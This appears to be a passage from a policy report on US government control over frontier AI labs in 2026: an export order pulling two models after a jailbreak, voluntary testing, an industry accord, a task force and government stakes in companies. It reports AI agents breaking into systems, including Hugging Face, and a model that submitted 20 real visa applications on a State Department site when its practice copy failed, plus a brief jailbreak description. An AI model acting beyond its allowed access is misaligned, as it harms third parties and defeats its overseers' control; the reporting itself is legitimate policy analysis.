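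In September the framework was still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither side has to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did disclose one, saying the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions. Semafor's columnist thought there was little to hide yet, and that the scheme's real use was to give the government a head start on new hacking tools. If he is right, the arrangement helps the NSA's intelligence work more than it protects the public.

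### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, announced that the company was switching off both models for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent the order to Dario Amodei under the export-control laws, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). So the ban applied to foreigners everywhere, and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Fable had hundreds of millions of users, and the company presumably couldn't check the citizenship of all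 of them that evening.

In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and understood the real trigger to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should block. The two explanations are compatible, because a jailbreak that opened up Fable's hacking skills would also help foreign spies.

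Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. It said the government gave it only verbal evidence of the technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. After reviewing a demonstration, the company reported that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but if its description is accurate, the same reasoning would have justified withdrawing its competitors' models, which Lutnick didn't do.

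| Date in 2026 | What the Commerce Department did | Who could use the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 12 | Barred access by all foreign nationals | Nobody, because Anthropic switched both models off |
| June 26 | Allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 | Selected companies and agencies; Fable 5 stayed off |
| June 30 | Dropped the license requirement for both models | Fable 5 customers worldwide, from July 1 |

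In his letter of June 26, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

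#### What legal power did Lutnick use?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The article quotes a June 30 letter in which Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports. So on June 12 he had imposed a licensing requirement and granted no licenses.

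The wording of his first letter points to a rule in the export regulations that lets the bureau tell a single company, by letter, that it needs a license for a product because military intelligence users in certain countries might get hold of it. The bureau doesn't have to publish a draft or hold a hearing first. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the ordinary lawsuits that companies bring against federal agencies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

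A lab's one good argument against such an order would be that answering a foreigner's question may not export the model. Claude's customers never receive its weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Similarly, a bank doesn't export its computer by letting a foreigner check a balance. Anthropic complied within hours, so no court has considered the point.

Lutnick did not breach the order against licensing that Trump had signed ten days earlier. Its exclusion of licensing covers only what agencies do under one section, and elsewhere the order preserves every power that agencies already had by law. Together, these passages mean that Washington wouldn't build a licensing system for all models but could still demand a license for any one of them.

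#### How much power over release does this show?

This is the strongest evidence in the record of state power over release. The order was legally binding, Lutnick used it, and Anthropic hadn't asked for it. The company objected publicly but obeyed. For two weeks nobody could use either model without the government's approval. From June 26 Lutnick alone decided who got Mythos 5, though under the June 2 order he and the lab were supposed to choose the partners together.

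In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had let the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers spend thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, but this cooperation didn't protect the company. So a lab that passes the voluntary tests can't count on keeping its model on the market.

The power has limits, though. It depends on foreigners' access to a model, so it would have little force against a lab that sold only to Americans and could prove it. Commerce stopped a product that was already on sale, and it has not claimed a general right to approve new ones. To get the models back, the company made promises about security. No demand for shares, new training or a different usage policy has become public. Officials also wanted Mythos 5 for themselves and for companies that run important systems, which is why it came back first. Each side needed something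 from the other, and they bargained, as they would under fusion, but Lutnick could wait longer because the company was losing sales every day.

Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order had none of those qualities.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS read the June 2 order as a sign that people who want faster AI development still dominate the White House. They doubt it will change much, because most of the big developers were already letting CAISI test their models and the order mainly brings in more agencies. They also see the cut from 90 days to 30 as a concession to the industry.

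Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), written two days after the signing, takes nearly the opposite view. The law firm argues that the core of the May draft survived, including the classified government review. It notes that Trump did not specify what happens to a lab that declines to take part. Agencies could create rewards for taking part, and voluntary standards tend to become conditions for federal contracts.

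CSIS reads the text correctly, but it published its analysis before the Fable order, and Lutnick's action makes a government request harder to refuse. A lab considering skipping the 30-day window now knows that the same government can cut off most of the world's access to its product in an afternoon, without having to explain its reasons in detail. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic similarly showed the risk of resisting the government over how models are used. When the White House then publicly named Meta as the company that hadn't yet signed, Meta's lawyers would have had both events in mind.

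The best evidence for the CSIS view is that Meta had still not joined in late June and no report links that to any penalty. Settling the matter would require seeing whether the government retaliates against a lab that releases a covered model without offering it to the government first. Such a case is hard to spot because secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing which models are covered or which labs took part.

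In November 2026, Trump claimed that an AI executive had been threatened with jail. The claim is uncorroborated, so this report does not rely on it. If someone did make such a threat, it would show coercion far beyond anything in the published orders.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies rather than regulating them.

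In the one-page text, each company agrees to four layers of oversight for its models: its own controls, a safety team on staff, outside auditors or evaluators, and a board committee that follows up on problems, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The auditors should check whether models work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to keep their models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That promise was a response to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

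None of the accord's four layers gives a government official a vote on a release. The auditor works for the company, and the committee belongs to its board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the whole text as voluntary, and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump praised the companies for policing themselves.

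On December 3 the signers met officials and agreed to announce by December 31 how they would monitor whether models access systems they shouldn't, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies will "aim" to have it meet by the same January date. Two months after the signing, the Accord still had no penalty.

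### The trade commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can impose penalties, or at least obtain them. On September 30 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). So the Accord didn't cause the inquiry, though news of the inquiry came out a day after the Accord.

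The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and sworn answers, which companies can't refuse the way they can refuse a CAISI test. For a first offense it normally seeks an order rather than a fine, but its orders often last 20 years and require outside assessors. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

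That gives the FTC a way to make the Accord more binding. If a lab falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its model, the commission could call the statement deceptive. A settlement could also make voluntary audits compulsory for that lab. The FTC couldn't easily stop a model from launching, because it would need evidence that a practice involving that particular product was unfair or deceptive. By early December the inquiry had produced no public case.

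### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton in charge. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the case for blacklisting it; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their job is to study the risks of AI, recommend what part the government should play and consider how far existing powers go, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

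The group's first case was an accident at Anthropic, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic had been testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, between May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

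The Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair the harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The group warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" but didn't specify the consequences (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A memo from four officials can't create a legal duty, though a company that hid a break-in could still have trouble under other laws.

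At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted a charter and divided up the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists the assignments:

- Michael leads on incident reporting and response, and designs the channel through which labs warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Kupor leads on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads on law enforcement and responsibility.
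- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, oversee the Accord.
- David Sacks leads a risk study.

Clayton added that any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the risk study comes from the president's council of science advisers and covers three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

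The group has 120 days to make its recommendations. The deadline is February 1, 2027, if counted from the October 4 announcement, or February 12 if counted from the charter.

Whether incident reports will become compulsory is still undecided. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He said developers cannot blame an autonomous system, and that the group had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems. The rules published so far are voluntary. The day after the first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued recommended practices for handling incidents during model training.

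In November the Force moved further away from threats. At a meeting on November 12, officials discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the Force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Lutnick, Cairncross and the White House science adviser also discussed the pre-release tests, which remain voluntary.

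There is a sensible case for the softer approach, because labs know about their own accidents long before anyone else, and a lab that expects a lawsuit has a reason to stay quiet. OpenAI and others disclosed several break-ins by their agents weeks or months late, some only after outside researchers had found them. But this history also supports mandatory reporting, since companies that were free to keep quiet often did. A government can combine the two approaches, as in aviation, where the law requires people to report accidents and those who volunteer smaller mistakes are treated leniently.

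A mandatory rule would need a legal basis. The Force could ask Congress for one, or Trump could revive the Defense Production Act power that Biden used to collect information about training runs. Meanwhile, the Justice Department could press individual cases. Its own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on November 5, coordinates prosecutions and civil suits involving AI, and prosecutors may have to notify it before they bring charges, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force is also supposed to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", so it seems unlikely to propose licensing.

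### Bills since the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. By the start of December there were plans but no new law on releases, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California. Politico reports that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for labs that use AI to build better AI. It would override state laws only where they are weaker. The Trump administration's draft for Congress takes the opposite approach, with a "minimally burdensome" standard. More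 than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus that plans to investigate system malfunctions.

On November 18, California published recommendations for legislation to close what it called a federal oversight "gap" through safety standards, continuing supervision of developers and powers to respond in emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

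Reports, audits and disclosure would give officials more information about a model but no power to stop its launch. The proposals for that power come from outside Congress. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that carry a risk of catastrophe, and on November 30 Amodei asked for the government to have a similar power. Under such a law, decisions like the one Lutnick made in June would follow criteria that labs could read beforehand, and labs could presumably appeal in court. The law would also cover models that never leave the country, which Lutnick's order could not.

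## Is the government becoming an owner of AI companies?

By early December 2026 the federal government had announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier lab. It had taken stakes in dozens of other companies, including the chipmaker Intel, and Trump had talked since June about taking stakes in the labs too. The Intel deal is the best documented and shows what a government stake in an AI company might involve.

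### What Intel gave and what it got

On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million new shares to the Commerce Department, equal to 9.9 percent of the company, in return for $8.87 billion. The terms are in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors. None of the money was new. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants that the Biden administration had awarded Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program under which Intel makes chips for the government. The average price was $20.47 a share ($8.87 billion ÷ 433.3 million), below the market price.

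*How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, argues that Intel gave the stock away for free, because the government had already promised the money. Intel (2025) called the deal an investment. The column is right that the government put in nothing extra, but Intel did gain something. The grants had depended on milestones, such as finishing a factory or reaching a production target, as Kasanmascheff explains in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. When the deal closed on August 27, Intel received the $5.7 billion without having to meet those milestones. In return for shares, the government gave up these conditions on what Intel builds, along with its right to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants or share in the profits from them.

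Those shares carry little power:

- The government has no board seat and no right to inside information.
- It must vote for the board's candidates and proposals, and against any that the board doesn't recommend.
- It can vote as it likes only on actions that would break the agreement, seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, or stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal.
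- It could not sell during the first year, and after that it can sell only through large public offerings handled by a group of banks.

The voting rule mainly helps Intel's management. If every shareholder votes and the government holds the full 9.9 percent, the board needs another 40.1 percent of the total to reach half, or 44.5 percent of the votes cast by everyone else (40.1 ÷ 90.1). Without the government's shares, it would need 50 percent. Intel warned investors in the filing that the deal would reduce their influence.

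Two other clauses give the government more of a hold on Intel. The first is a warrant, which is a right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. The government can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry (chipmaking) business falls below 51 percent within five years. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, valued the government's shares at about $24 billion in early November 2026, or roughly $55 each. At that price, the government would make about $8.5 billion from the warrant at the other shareholders' expense, which makes it costly for Intel to sell its factories.

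The second clause covers the 158.7 million shares for Secure Enclave, which are held in escrow and go to the government as it pays Intel for the work. If the program ends with 100 million shares still in escrow, the government gets 50 million without paying for them and Intel cancels the rest, whatever the reason for the missing payments. By Kasanmascheff's figures, Intel released about 24 million of these shares in the first nine months of 2026. The government may therefore own considerably less than the 9.9 percent reported in headlines.

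### Who asked for the deal?

The government proposed that Intel exchange grants for shares, and it pressed hard. Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign on August 7, 2025, because of his business ties to China. They met at the White House four days later, and Trump said afterwards that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job", as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2025) *Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker*. The Commerce Department proposed the exchange on August 18, and Intel signed on August 22.

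TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) describes a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, against the board and the Commerce Department. The suit cites Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce lawyer told the company's finance chief that Trump expected to announce a deal that Friday. The lawyer warned that if the board refused, there could be consequences he couldn't predict. Paisner says the board heard of the demand only two days before the signing. His account is one side of a lawsuit, though the notes it cites are Intel's own. Intel also needed the cash because its revenue was falling, so the pressure may not have been the only reason it agreed.

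In August 2026, Intel sold $20 billion of new shares, the first test of the government's "passive" role. The government didn't buy any, so its percentage stake fell slightly. Commerce Secretary Lutnick approved the plan after Intel's chief executive, Tan, contacted him, according to a Semafor report cited in Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*. Intel's summary of the agreement mentions no right to approve share sales. If the report is right, Tan sought approval for an ordinary business decision. He had good reason to, since the Commerce Department also pays for Secure Enclave and issues export licenses.

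The investment made a large profit on paper. Phillips puts the stake at about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, before the shares lost 60 percent of their value. Trump still cited a figure of about $60 billion in late September, when he argued for more such deals.

### Stakes in 41 companies

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 41 companies in which the government has acquired stakes during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's estimate in June was about 20. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 49 investments worth $30.8 billion, a figure cited in Osmonbekov's (2026) *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*.

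The government's stakes take several forms. The Pentagon said it would buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which makes rare-earth magnets. The Energy Department let Lithium Americas postpone loan payments in return for warrants on 5 percent of the company. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, gave the government a stake of about 2 percent in a 2026 agreement with the Commerce Department.

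By early June 2026 the portfolio also included quantum-computing companies, whose machines use the physics of very small particles to work on some problems that ordinary computers handle badly. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names IBM and GlobalFoundries as examples. The government often gets such stakes in return for federal money that wasn't supposed to require them, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*.

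Most of these companies supply minerals, metals or components. They are relevant to AI as part of its infrastructure, and even there the government has no stake in Nvidia. CSIS thinks the investments could make these supplies more secure, but it also warns of favoritism and poor company performance.

### A cut of Nvidia's sales to China

The government takes money from Nvidia but owns no stake in the company. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales in China in exchange for export licenses. In December Trump let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip there for a 25 percent cut, according to Osmonbekov. Mint (2026) puts the share at 15 to 20 percent, but 25 percent matches the tariff that Trump imposed on some advanced chips in January 2026.

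The tariff gets around the Constitution, which forbids Congress to tax exports but allows taxes on imports. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, and those bound for China must first come to the United States for testing, so the government can charge the tariff when they arrive.

This arrangement gives the government revenue but no shareholder votes. The government would collect $250 million on $1 billion of H200 sales. It controls those sales through its licensing power, which it already had. The payments may weaken that control, because officials who are supposed to keep powerful chips out of China now bring in more money when they approve a sale.

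### Proposals for the labs

The idea of a government stake in the AI labs came from OpenAI. Sam Altman pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to a NOTUS report cited in Ma's (2026) *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Under his plan, AI companies would voluntarily give shares to the government, and Americans would receive the dividends. In April 2026 OpenAI published a version of the idea, called a "Public Wealth Fund", in a set of economic policy proposals. Industry supporters had in mind stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*.

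Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted far more. On June 2 he announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The shares would go into a public fund with votes, board seats and dividends. Reports describe the result as half ownership. If a company paid with new shares, it would have to double its share count to give the fund half. A company with 1,000 shares that issued only 500 more would give the fund a third.

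Three days later, Trump told reporters that "pieces" of the companies could go to the American public, and that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. He said he had spoken to all the big companies and would invite them to the White House, perhaps the following week. NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’* cites a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic was not in talks about giving the government equity.

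In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint. That would have spread the cost to rivals that hadn't asked for the arrangement. Both Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

Trump last gave a clear answer on the labs in a TIME interview on September 28, covered in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). He said he would not nationalize the frontier labs. Asked why the government hadn't taken shares in them as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." No agreement with a lab has surfaced since.

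Altman's offer makes sense for a lab. Giving up 5 percent voluntarily costs far less than being forced to give up 50, and a government that owns shares has a reason to want the company to do well. Lichtenberg, less charitably, considers a public stake in OpenAI a bailout, because the company's own documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. OpenAI's talk of a federal "backstop" in November 2025 had already raised that suspicion. A donated stake wouldn't commit the government to rescue OpenAI, but it would be harder to let the company fail if every household expected a dividend from it.

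Two senators have also proposed that the government study nationalization. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and give Congress options for managing the development of superintelligence, including nationalization. The bill itself wouldn't nationalize any company. Its testing program would matter more to the labs in the short run, because developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system.

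### The return of Jensen Huang

Trump's most direct intervention in a company's leadership was at Nvidia, where the government held no stake. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on November 11, 2026, after affairs that included one with Alice Huang, an unrelated businesswoman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government denies that she was a spy, and the attorney general said on November 12 that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Nvidia's chairman said on November 17 that the board did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back. On November 22 the board voted unanimously to bring him back, according to filings cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*.

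CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes the weekend in between. Trump and Vice President Vance spoke repeatedly with Huang, board members and their lawyers. The board wanted to know whether the government regarded Huang as a security risk, what Trump would say publicly, and whether the attorney general would confirm that Huang was not under investigation. Officials gave those assurances about him but not about Alice Huang. The two sides also discussed the wording of Trump's announcement, and the White House told directors what they could reveal about the assurances.

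#### Did the White House force the board's hand?

Trump says he persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he told CNBC (Action News Jax, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Huang denies this, and told employees that the directors had reviewed the facts themselves (Kanchwala, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Denies Trump's Influence In His Reinstatement*). Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said that Trump had only made sure the board had the correct information (The National, 2026, *White House official defends Jensen Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia CEO*).

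Trump probably exaggerates his part in Huang's reinstatement. Nvidia's share price had fallen sharply, and CBS News reports that the board was privately telling the White House before the weekend that it was serious about bringing Huang back. But Huang's denial also goes too far. Nvidia announced that its directors had relied on input from "senior levels of the United States government" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*).

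Huang also confirmed part of the story under oath, telling the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Vance had called him and offered the board access to officials who would vouch for him, as IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me'* reported. He had spoken to Trump twice while out of the job.

Trump told the Wall Street Journal that he had gone further, assuring the board that his administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible violations of export or securities laws if it rehired Huang. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and CBS News describes narrower assurances. If Trump's account is accurate, directors considering someone else had to wonder whether the same promise would apply. The FBI, the Justice Department and the securities regulator still had open investigations when Huang returned, so the White House had not closed the matter.

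In Convergence Analysis's list of ways to control a company, choosing its executives is the most drastic form of government control over management. The government did not go that far with Nvidia, because the board voted and Huang wanted the job. Still, the government influenced who runs the most important supplier of AI chips, through its power to investigate the company and to clear its chief executive.

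The president's Nvidia stock complicates any claim that he acted in the national interest. He held between $13 million and $62 million of it at the end of August, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in Truthout's *Huang Claims He Wasn’t Aware Trump Had Tens of Millions Invested*, and the shares rose by more than 30 percent on the day Nvidia announced Huang's return. The White House says outside financial institutions manage his investments independently.

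#### A stake in Nvidia?

Trump told CNBC on the day of the announcement that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. The worry is reasonable, since the government had information about investigations and licensing decisions that ordinary investors lacked. A day later, he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". Semafor then reported that he was weighing a stake, but he had not announced one by early December.

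### Do shares bring control?

The terms of a stake matter more than its size. The table compares two deals in force with two proposals for the labs.

| | Intel | U.S. Steel | OpenAI's reported offer | Senator Sanders's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 9.9 percent, including shares in escrow | One golden share | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| Votes | With the board, apart from three exceptions | Veto over listed decisions | No terms published | Full voting rights |
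| Board seat | None | Power to name a director | No terms published | Yes |
| Who proposed it | Government | Government | The company | A senator |
| Status | In force | In force | Proposal | Bill |

Trump obtained the golden share in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The share has almost no financial value, but it lets him veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad and closing plants early. That September, according to press reports, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill after Lutnick warned that Trump would use the veto. The government's Intel stake is worth billions but gives it no comparable power over Intel's plants, apart from the penalty Intel would face for giving up its foundry business.

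A 5 percent stake with ordinary voting rights would give the government little control over a lab. If the government voted for a proposal, the proposal would need 47.4 percent of the remaining votes to pass (45 ÷ 95) instead of 50 percent. That could decide a close vote, but managers and directors, rather than shareholders, decide what OpenAI trains and when it releases a model. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring also gave its nonprofit foundation the power to appoint the company's directors, so a holder of ordinary shares might not get a say over the board.

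A golden share in a lab, by contrast, could give the government vetoes with no dividends and a holding close to zero percent. A veto over the release of models that fail a security test, for example, would provide by contract the power that Lutnick had to use export law to exercise in June 2026. A veto over moving model weights abroad would restore part of the control the government gave up when it withdrew Biden's diffusion rule. Nobody in the administration has publicly proposed a golden share in a lab, and Trump has talked almost entirely about money.

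Owning shares could even weaken the government's control over AI companies. Axios calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and points out that the government would then want the company to grow. If the government held 5 percent of a lab worth $1 trillion, and an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market cut the lab's value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on its shares. That is a small sum for the Treasury, but a president who boasts about his profit on Intel might hesitate before giving such an order.

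Owning shares in one lab could also distort how the government treats the others. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, compares this to a referee having a personal stake in one of the teams. The government licenses chips, tests models and awards Pentagon contracts, so a lab it partly owned would have an advantage over Anthropic or Meta even if no official meant to favor it. Altman's suggestion that all the leading labs contribute equal stakes would reduce this problem, although startups would still be at a disadvantage.

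### The arguments for and against public ownership

Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders make the most detailed case for a government takeover in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that the labs may never make a lasting profit because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their advantage within months, rival models perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly behind. Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the labs if investors give up on them.

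They would split each lab in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress. The part that runs them would work like a public water or power company, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. They expect more open models, no influence from advertisers, properly licensed training data and fewer duplicate training runs. This would be full state command, because public bodies would own the labs and control training, release and infrastructure.

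Buying the labs after a crash would answer the objection that they cost too much. But the crash has not come, and Anthropic held its record share sale three months after the essay appeared. The plan for staff is also weak. Schneier and Sanders say that the labs' value lies in their scientists and engineers, yet they would cut pay to civil-service levels and let anyone who objects leave. Meta and Google would presumably hire many of those who left. If cheap rivals really are nearly as good, it is also unclear why the public needs to rescue these two companies rather than pay for an open model. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs without having bought a private one.

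Senator Sanders supports public ownership for a different reason. He wants the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans, and his bill would give it the votes to try. A licensing law could also let the government block such decisions, without taking half of each company. But it couldn't pay out a share of the profits, so the case for his tax depends mainly on who should profit from AI.

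David Sacks opposes public ownership because he fears a "central government AI". He argues that a state that owned the systems people rely on for information could rewrite history, watch citizens on a mass scale and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He also warned that nationalization would speed up a merging of companies and government that he thinks is already under way. His argument is strong against the 50 percent plan, which comes with votes and board seats, but applies much less to a passive 5 percent stake. The government also doesn't need shares to use AI for surveillance, as the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" in its contracts showed, and Sacks's fears apply just as well to those contracts.

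The Cato Institute's objection also applies to small stakes, because it concerns who authorized them. When the government took shares in banks during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had passed a law authorizing it. DeHaven says the current portfolio grew without such a law. Intel told its investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find its deal unauthorized and void it. The Intel deal would also be hard to repeat with an AI lab. Intel had billions in unpaid grants that the government could turn into shares, while OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their revenue from customers. To get a stake in a lab, the government would need a gift of shares, money from Congress or a tax like Senator Sanders's. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have already asked for documents on several of the existing stakes.

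## How much do AI companies shape the government's decisions?

The idea of a government stake in the labs came from Sam Altman, and Nvidia's board bargained with the White House over Jensen Huang's return. Close ties between the government and the companies therefore don't show by themselves that the government is in charge, because they could look much the same if the companies were directing the government.

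In that second possibility, called capture, the state does what an industry wants, even against the judgment of its own officials. One way to tell the possibilities apart is to ask who ended up with a result they had opposed. Under command, a company does, as Anthropic did when it objected to the order against Claude Fable 5 but obeyed it. Under capture, the officials do, and under fusion, both sides accept terms they had resisted.

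The test doesn't work when everyone wanted the same thing from the start, as the Energy Department and AMD presumably did with their shared supercomputers. It also requires knowing what people wanted beforehand, which reporters established unusually well for the executive order that President Trump declined to sign on May 21, 2026.

### The signing that Trump called off

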